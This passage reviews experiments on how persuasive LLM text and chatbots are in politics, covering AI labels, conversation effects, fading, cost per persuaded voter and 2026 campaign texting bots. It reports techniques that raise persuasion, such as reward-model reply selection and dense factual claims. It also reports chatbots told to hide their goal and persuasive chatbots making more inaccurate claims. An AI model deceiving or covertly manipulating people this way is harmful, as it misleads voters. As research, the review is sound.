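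A writer can also tailor a message to the conversation it joins. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) applies this to counterspeech, meaning replies to hateful posts. So tailoring can sometimes help, but the large experiments that used voters' demographic data don't support the fear that it makes LLM text much more persuasive.

### The pooled result

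*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared LLMs directly with humans, with 17,422 participants in total. It reports the difference in persuasiveness as Hedges' g, a standardised effect size with a slight correction for small samples. A positive g means the LLM was more persuasive.

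The pooled g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is an LLM advantage of half a point. A typical reader of the LLM text would end up more favourable than about 51% of the people who read the human text, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

On the same scale, the interval for the pooled result runs from 1.2 points in favour of the humans to 2.3 points in favour of the LLMs. Differences of this size can matter because persuasive effects are small. Bai and colleagues' messages moved people by only 2 to 4 points in total. The pooled result therefore rules out a huge gap between LLMs and humans, but an advantage that would matter to a campaign is still possible.

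Hölbling and colleagues also estimate that about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. LLMs may therefore be more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others, even though the average difference is near zero. The researchers tested whether the variation depended on which LLM was used, the topic or the format, and no single factor was significant. A statistical model that combined all the factors explained most of the variation, but with only 12 estimates, such a model can fit noise.

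The result is also weaker evidence about written messages than it seems. Five of the 12 estimates come from live conversations. Of the seven from single messages, five are for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and two are for GPT-4. Two of the seven are based on readers' ratings of how effective the message seemed, not on opinion change. The pool doesn't include the experiment with political consultants.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the pool is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements in the experiment with 5,267 people, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models beat standard campaign advertisements. Newer systems have also become more persuasive than experts in conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. "About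 as good as a human" is a reasonable summary of how models from 2022 to 2024 performed with single messages, but it may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### Why a tie still matters

LLM text can help a persuader even if it is no more persuasive than human text, because it costs almost nothing to produce. How much it helps depends on the share of the persuader's budget that would otherwise go to writing.

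Suppose a campaign mails one letter to 100,000 voters. The writer charges $1,000, and printing and postage come to $50,000. Replacing the writer with an LLM saves about 2% of the total, so what Kunievsky calls the cost of persuasion barely changes.

A group that wanted to post 10,000 individual replies in online discussions would have to pay human writers $12,500, at five minutes per reply and $15 an hour. An LLM could write them all for a small fraction of that, so the main remaining expenses would be accounts and posting. Even if LLM text is only as persuasive as human text, it makes this kind of campaign possible for people who could never have paid human writers.

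Bai and colleagues point out that campaigns with little money might gain the most from LLMs, since rich ones can already hire experts. That would narrow the gap between large and small organisations, and it would also help a small group pretend to be a large one.

Cheap text doesn't make readers' attention any cheaper, though, and if everyone sends more messages, voters may delete more of them unread.

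### What an AI label does

Readers rarely know when they are reading LLM text. In late 2022, about 94% of those who read Bai and colleagues' LLM messages about assault weapons thought a human had written them. By late 2023, in the experiment with political consultants, 22% of people who read GPT-4's messages named an AI as the likely author, but so did 25% of people who had read only human messages. Readers had become more suspicious without getting any better at telling LLM text from human text.

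Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written about one of four policies. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. About 95% of the people with the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those with the human label.

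Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, but this is a before-and-after change with no comparison group, so it isn't comparable with the 2 to 4 points in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The comparison between labels is sound. Support rose by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and the interval includes a loss of at most about 1.7 points from the AI label. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

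Messages with the AI label did slightly worse than those with the human label, but the 1.0-point gap could easily be chance. The penalty for the AI label was clearer among older readers, at about 3 points. Few people had strong views about the policies, such as paying college athletes, so a label might matter more on a divisive issue.

The newest evidence comes from chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label disclosing this on 1,500 British adults who discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot. Participants' views moved 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The label made little difference because at least 98% of people in every group could already tell that they were talking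 to an AI.

A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their views moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their heads and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, a form of accountability that the AI label alone didn't produce. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure caused these effects, though the order to deceive is more alarming than the chatbot's position.

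A milder warning may be less effective. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-ups warned readers that an advertisement might be targeting their personality. The targeted advertisements kept a persuasive advantage despite the warnings.

Trust often does fall when people learn that an AI wrote a text. Palmer and Spirling's judges rated the LLM lower once they knew it was the author, and the researchers suggest that voters may see such models as dangerous. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. This would explain how readers can dislike AI authors and still be persuaded by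 them.

Labels seem to have more effect when readers rely on the adviser's authority. The same survey describes an experiment in which people were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on a lawyer's, but the LLM's advantage disappeared once they learned which was which. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Few people can check medical advice for themselves, so they depend on its source more than they would for an argument about college athletes, which they can judge without knowing who wrote it.

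An AI label sometimes makes readers more receptive to a message. Stanford University describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek in which everyone read the same arguments against their own views. People were more open to the arguments if they thought an AI had written them, because they expected an AI to be better informed and less biased than a human opponent. The effect doesn't depend on whether the arguments are true, so a propagandist might want to add the label.

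Readers often trust an author less when they know it is an AI, but labeling an ordinary policy argument as AI-written makes little or no difference to how much it persuades them. A government that wants to weaken covert persuasion would do better to require disclosure of who is behind a message and what they want.

### Sounding professional

LLM text sounds more professional than most people's writing. Readers in Bai and colleagues' experiments thought the LLM messages came from better informed, more logical and less angry writers than the human messages did, and usually didn't suspect AI involvement. The LLM messages also used longer words and needed about one more year of schooling to read. But they changed readers' views no more than the human messages did.

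One reason may be that polished writing also has drawbacks. The human writers used "I" more and told more stories, and readers found them somewhat more distinctive. Bai and colleagues estimate that seeming logical and seeming well informed each added about 0.4 points to the LLM's effect, while seeming less distinctive reduced it by about 0.6 points and seeming less original by about 0.7. These estimates are rough, because people who liked a message for other reasons may also have rated its author more highly.

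The study of 24 models had a similar result. The length of a message, its reading level and its emotional and moral language didn't reliably predict how persuasive a model was. The only reliable predictor was whether the model had written coherent text that argued for the assigned position. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on this measure persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

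This experiment didn't test whether the same is true of human writing. If it is, LLM editing could greatly help someone whose complaint to the council is hard to follow, but would do little for a consultant.

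## Experiments with conversation: how far a chatbot moves opinion

LLMs and humans are nearly equally persuasive when writing single messages, but this may be a poor guide to what happens when people can reply. A chatbot can answer each objection as it is raised, while the writer of a single message has to guess what readers will object to.

### What a conversation adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with an LLM instructed to argue for it, and rated it again straight afterwards. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments used 19 LLMs and 707 statements on subjects from housing to national security. Participants received the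 same payment whether they stayed for two exchanges or ten, and the average chat lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of chatting with it. GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 points, and chatting with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading its message did. GPT-4.5's message moved readers 6.9 points, and chatting moved people 3.6 points more.

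Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. One difference is that their interactive versions encouraged people to think the issue through, while most of Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots simply argued. A nine-minute chat also contains far more material than a 200-word message, so the chat's greater effect could come from that material rather than from the replies. A fair test would need a message as long as the chat.

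### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. Hackenburg and colleagues also give a baseline for each comparison:

| Change | Gain, in points | Baseline effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
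| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row comes from a line fitted across all the models:

change in effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power / old computing power)

A hundredfold increase in computing power would therefore add about 3.2 points. But among models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. OpenAI had changed something in post-training, and the change had a larger effect than the hundredfold increase would be expected to have.

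The researchers also tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive chats from the first experiment. This had no clear effect. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 chats to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. This raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

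Almost anyone with a laptop can run a model that small, but collecting tens of thousands of chats, with each person's opinion recorded before and after, is harder. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in this research, won't share most transcripts from a later experiment, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

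Personal information added little, at most a point, with any of the three methods the researchers used. This agrees with most experiments on tailored messages. But a chatbot with no prior information about someone can still adapt to what that person types, so the comparison measures the value of extra information, not of tailoring as a whole.

Each chatbot also followed one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic questions and shared experiences). Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved them 8.3 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing moved them less.

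Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strategies alone are weak evidence. The full set of conditions provides better evidence. Across them, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models that companies had trained. But the researchers never randomly assigned the number of claims, so a model that makes more claims may be more persuasive for other reasons too.

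### Candidates and a ballot question

People often hold opinions on individual policies loosely, but most voters already have a view of the main candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, then measured preference between the two on a 0 to 100 scale.

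These experiments compared two opposing chatbots, with no neutral group. If each chatbot moved people 5 points in its direction, the two groups would end up 10 points apart. Readers therefore need to roughly halve the results below before comparing them with Hackenburg and colleagues' effects.

| Election | Gap between opposing chatbots, in points | Gap when told to avoid facts |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris and Trump | 2.9 | not tested |
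| Canada: Carney and Poilievre | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland: Trzaskowski and Nawrocki | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The US effect was small, probably because Americans had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. A statistical model based mainly on people's answers before the chat explained 94% of the variation in their answers afterward in the US, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland.

The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre one. In the US, the equivalent gap for Harris was 3.1 points. American supporters of each candidate also became about 2 points more likely to say they would vote after talking to a chatbot that supported their candidate.

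The largest effects came from a Massachusetts ballot question on legalising psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the "no" chatbot. Among people with strong views, whom Lin and colleagues compared with a control group, opponents moved 14.8 points towards "yes" and supporters moved 5.6 points towards "no". There were only 99 strong opponents, so the effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

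Strong opponents of the measure also became more favourable to legalising drugs in general, by 7.6 points. They did not become more favourable to legalising cannabis, possibly because they already had firmer opinions about it.

Participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters may be more suspicious of a real campaign's chatbot, or may never open it.

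### Against a campaign video

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested whether a chatbot persuades people better than the methods campaigns already use. They ran the first experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 people and the second that November with another 6,157. In the first, some participants chatted with an LLM that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Others watched either a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing for the same policy or a video unrelated to politics.

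The chatbots raised the share of people in favour of the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5. This share includes anyone who expressed any support, but not those who were indifferent. All four models tested were more persuasive than the video, with Claude Sonnet 4 the most persuasive and Grok 4 the least.

The comparison is lopsided because a typical chat ran to seven turns and contained 614 words from the chatbot, while a one-minute video has perhaps 150. If these chats took about nine minutes, like the seven-turn chats in the UK, the chatbots gained about 2 points per minute and the video at least 13. Nine videos in a row wouldn't be nine times as persuasive, but a campaign that can get only one minute of a voter's time should probably use the video.

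The experiment was also supposed to include a human video against raising the federal minimum wage, but those participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. Chen and colleagues moved them into the comparison group and used a result from an earlier experiment instead, in which such a video had an effect of 0.097. Reweighting the earlier participants to resemble the new ones lowered this figure to 0.059, compared with 0.136 for the chatbots. This doubled the chatbots' lead, although the two samples differed only slightly in their average characteristics. The immigration comparison is much more trustworthy because its participants were randomly assigned within one experiment.

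The November experiment tested newer models and had no human video, so three of the seven models were never directly compared with one. The chatbots in that experiment always argued against the participant's existing view. They were more persuasive when defending the liberal side of each issue, though the conservatives in the sample may simply have been easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately after treatment in both experiments, so they can't say whether the chatbots' advantage lasted beyond the session.

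### Against people who are good at persuading

A video can't respond to the viewer either, so a skilled human in the same chat window is a harder comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments that made this comparison from October 2025 to May 2026, with models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders were ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and could win up to £1,000. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether their partner was human.

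The AI systems beat the ordinary people by 8.2 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old chats. After the coaching, these debaters made about 50% more factual claims but weren't clearly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

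That lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an interval for the difference from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

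This also suggests that much of the gap between a chat and a 200-word message comes from the amount of material. It limits what the contest shows about human ability, because the debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. A canvasser talking to someone in person can deliver facts over four times as fast as the debaters, and can also use voice and facial expressions. The experiments covered only text between strangers, and nobody could paste in prepared answers.

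### Whether asking for facts helps

These results make it surprising that Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling chatbots to use facts. On immigration, the August models had an effect of 0.196 with the factual instructions and 0.210 with plain ones; on the minimum wage, the effects were 0.139 and 0.133. The factual instructions clearly reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 0.171 to 0.127, and in November they cut GPT-5's from 0.204 to 0.110. They seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the August gains were less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

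Chen and colleagues copied Hackenburg and colleagues' instructions exactly, so the wording can't explain why their results disagree. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had been at their most persuasive with those instructions, so something about GPT models may have changed since. Chen and colleagues also had an LLM rate 4,790 of the November chats for ten persuasion strategies. GPT-5 with plain instructions stood out for urging people to act, for instance by calling a representative. Such appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. But a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only after the person has started to agree, so these ratings can't show what caused the change.

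Lin and colleagues instead told some chatbots to avoid facts, which cut the effects in Canada and Poland by more than half. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make a chatbot worse in general. The two results are also compatible if the first few facts matter more than later ones, since removing all the facts would then reduce persuasion more than adding extra facts would increase it.

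The choice of issues may also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues used hundreds of issues, while Chen and colleagues used two that Americans have argued about for years. Facts should have less effect on people who have heard them before. The contests with human experts offer some support for this, since the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A decisive experiment would give old and new models the same two sets of instructions on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar issues. For now, there is much better evidence that chatbots need some facts to persuade than that asking them for more facts will help.

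### From opinion to action

Accountability depends on what people do, and someone can agree with a petition without signing it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

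A persuasive chat of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, factual argument about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, though it still added 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2, and a mixture of all the strategies added 23.7. The chats raised signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among the rest.

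Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuading people to believe something works differently from persuading them to act. Part of their evidence is that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, but with 15 versions to compare, a correlation of 0.5 could have gone unnoticed. The results for factual argument are more convincing, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies and found the same pattern in both experiments. Factual argument was one of the best ways to change opinions but was no better at getting signatures.

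An official who receives such a petition learns something true, since many of the extra signers already supported it. But the official may hear more from whichever side has the chatbot. This is a milder problem than forged letters, and identity checks wouldn't detect it.

AI also increased charitable donations in a test with canvassers from a fundraising firm. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm used to raise money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Nobody has yet shown effects this large on actions that require giving up more than a few pence or an email address.

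### A month later, and ten months later

Most of the change in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their first UK experiment after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests with human experts. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies answered the same questions again, typically ten months after their chats. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

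If the effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the loss comes early and what remains of the effect fades slowly, though they used different models and issues.

Evidence that the effect lasts is weaker for candidates. Lin and colleagues contacted their US participants again after more than a month and estimated that about a third of the change in preference remained. They checked whether the people whose answers changed most during the experiment were still furthest from their first answers at follow-up. Suppose someone's real view is 50 throughout, but they answer 45 before the chat, 52 after it and 50 a month later. They seem to have moved 7 points and kept 5 of them, even though the chatbot had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but this doesn't remove the problem.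 When they compared the randomly assigned groups directly, about 26% of the effect remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample that size.

The fading matters for Kunievsky's model because the model assumes that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. If an elite pays for a 13-point shift and only 2 points remain after ten months, lasting support costs it far more than the immediate effect suggests. The elite could do better by waiting until just before a vote. It could also repeat the conversations, but whether their effects add up is still unknown.

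### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims from their UK chats. The LLM scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate. On a sample of claims, its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model to choose replies made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

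The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot in the study. The most persuasive chats contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average chat contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. People in the most persuasive chats therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of five.

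False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. A model pushed to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones. If so, developers could reduce the falsehoods without losing much persuasion. There is slight evidence for this in the training that imitated successful chats, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same.

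Accuracy in election chats is harder to judge, because a low score can mean one-sided praise as well as false statements. Lin and colleagues' supplementary file includes a passage from a pro-Harris chatbot saying that Harris supported Medicare for All, a public health insurance plan she had dropped. An AI fact-checker scored the passage 25 out of 100. Another passage, which praised Harris's openness, scored 0, largely for being subjective and biased. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that chatbots could spread "uneven inaccuracies" about the two sides even when told to be truthful.

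### Whether this counts as reasoning

Facts changed opinions more than stories or personal data did, and chatbots lost much of their effect without them. This is mildly encouraging, because facts are better material for deliberation than flattery or threats. If people changed their minds after hearing a good argument that was new to them, that is what theorists of deliberation hope for.

Whether that happened depends on why more claims persuade more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In both cases, people could be reasoning about the claims. The third possibility is that people treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

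People in those contests were bad at spotting falsehoods. A persuader's share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. At 37 claims in about 14 minutes, a new one arrived every 23 seconds, too fast for most people to check.

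Gutmann and Thompson accept that citizens may rely on an expert they have independent grounds to trust, but these participants had no such grounds for trusting the chatbot. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, by Argyle, argues that good arguments can win only if people have reliable information about many positions. A persuasive chatbot presents only one, and even a careful listener can be misled by an accurate but one-sided list of claims.

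A careful listener should discount a list they know is one-sided. The Massachusetts voters without strong views apparently didn't discount enough, because random assignment left the two groups 22.7 points apart on the same ballot question. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's actual instructions halved its effect, so people who hadn't seen them were probably also trusting it too much. They deliberately used 60 issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots had been especially persuasive, so the disclosure worked on people who were relatively easy to move. Even a general warning before the chat seems to offer some protection, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

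Researchers could test more directly whether a chatbot's claims persuaded people by telling them afterwards which claims were false. Someone who had relied on those claims should move back towards their original view. If people kept their new view, that would suggest the claims had little to do with why they changed their minds.

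## Evidence from real campaigns and elections

In most of the conversation experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and asked for their opinions straight afterwards. A real campaign has to find voters who are willing to talk, and the effect has to last until they vote.

### From a survey effect to a vote

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, talk with its chatbot. If 5% of those people change their view, the campaign gains 1,000 supporters. If half of them return to their old view before election day, it keeps 500.

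If 60% of those 500 people vote, the campaign gains 300 votes, though a rival's chatbot may have won over just as many people. A voter who switches from the rival candidate takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so 300 switchers could narrow a gap by 600 votes.

The campaign's overall effect is the share of texted voters who talk to the chatbot, multiplied by the share of those it persuades and the share who stay persuaded. Even a chatbot that permanently persuaded everyone who talked to it would win over only 2% of the voters texted, because the rest never talk to it. Doubling the share who reply would increase the overall effect as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasive effect.

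Researchers have measured the middle of this chain best. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* also reports an earlier experiment with 5,198 people, in which a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower college fees by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of that increase remained. A three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect at both points in time. Other chatbot experiments found similar fading, so assuming that only half the converts are lost is optimistic for a conversation held a month before the vote, though perhaps not for one held in the final week.

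There is less evidence about whether messages affect voting. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) gives the main result in its title. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, tested whether a single text could get inactive voters to update their registration. In Ohio, 5% of the people they texted did so, compared with 4% of those they didn't text. So a text can cause a small political act, but updating a registration is very different from changing which candidate someone prefers. Nobody seems to have measured what happens when the same voter talks to chatbots from both sides.

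### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework* also tries to estimate the chain's costs. The study bought advertisements on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with its chatbot. The first batch cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. A second batch offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 typed at least one message and 73, fewer than 1%, typed two or more.

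The cheapest conversations, at $2.39 each, came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. The researchers assumed that each conversation would have the lasting 5-point effect from their experiment, so that one in 20 would produce a convert:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation / 0.05

The cost per persuaded voter works out to $48 for Prolific and $74 for the first Meta batch, compared with an estimated $100 for YouTube video advertisements.

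Chatbots look cheaper, but only because the researchers treated the two methods differently. They had asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where viewers pay less attention. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for the advertisements and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. Other assumptions give very different results:

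| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Cost per voter persuaded by advertisements | Cost per voter persuaded by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements 1%, chatbot 100% (the researchers' choice) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| Advertisements 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

If advertisements keep more than about 2% of their effect, they cost less per persuaded voter than even the cheapest chatbot conversations. This comparison also uses a high price for advertisements, $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals reported paying in 2024. Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, advertisements would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if they kept only 1% of their effect.

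Somebody who chooses to chat is probably paying more attention than somebody waiting for a YouTube advertisement to end, so the effects measured in experiments may need to be adjusted downward less for chatbots than for advertisements. They still need some adjustment, because the researchers compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through Meta.

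Chatbots have become more persuasive since this experiment, but they are still less cost-effective than short videos. In the later immigration experiment, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a short video, while a conversation costs about 50 times as much as a video view.

Persuasion through conversations with a language model is also hard to scale up. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. The researchers estimate that showing their Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would persuade about 57,000. "Persuaded" here means newly supporting a policy on college fees, which may not affect how someone votes.

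### Chatbots that text voters

In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used chatbots much like those in the experiments. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) explains that a person usually writes the first text, and an AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns give these chatbots approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The chatbots record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

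One user, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. This is hard to check because the firms that sell these chatbots say their clients prefer not to discuss them. One such firm, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and wanted more than 100 in 2026, but had about half that many by July.

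The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026, described in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 (about 1%) replied. With the example's other numbers, 10,000 conversations would leave Taylor with 250 extra supporters. She won easily, so the chatbot almost certainly didn't decide the race.

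Another firm, Vector Political, told Javaid it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about one for every hundred texts. It also said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Both sets of figures can be true if each person received several texts. All these numbers come from organisations with an interest in making the chatbots look popular, and some of the replies may have been requests to stop.

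Starting conversations with voters by text doesn't look much cheaper than starting them through ads on Meta. If each text cost 3 cents, which is only a guess, the Wisconsin campaign paid about $3.30 per reply. Replies may also get harder to obtain. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters now ignore campaign texts and that companies like Apple have made them easier to filter out.

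Nobody appears to have published a measured effect of these chatbots on votes. A simple comparison of people who got the texts with people who didn't would be unlikely to detect an effect. If Defend Our Courts had picked half of its 1.1 million voters at random and texted only them, the confidence interval for the effect on Taylor's support would extend about 0.19 percentage points either side of the estimate, even if the group could learn how everyone voted. If 1% replied and 5 in 100 of those changed their view, the true effect would be only 0.05 points.

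A campaign could do better by randomising after people reply. Half of the 10,000 could get a chatbot that argues for the candidate, and the other half could get one that only answers questions about where and when to vote. The margin of error would then be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. Ballots are secret, so the campaign would have to survey people about their choice, but public records would show who voted.

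Even if these chatbots persuade hardly anyone, they could change what candidates learn about voters. Convos gives campaigns details of the questions and frustrations voters raise most often, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. A candidate with few volunteers could hear from thousands of people this way. But the 1% who reply may be quite unlike the rest, and a campaign that knows what annoys voters can write better slogans without changing any policies.

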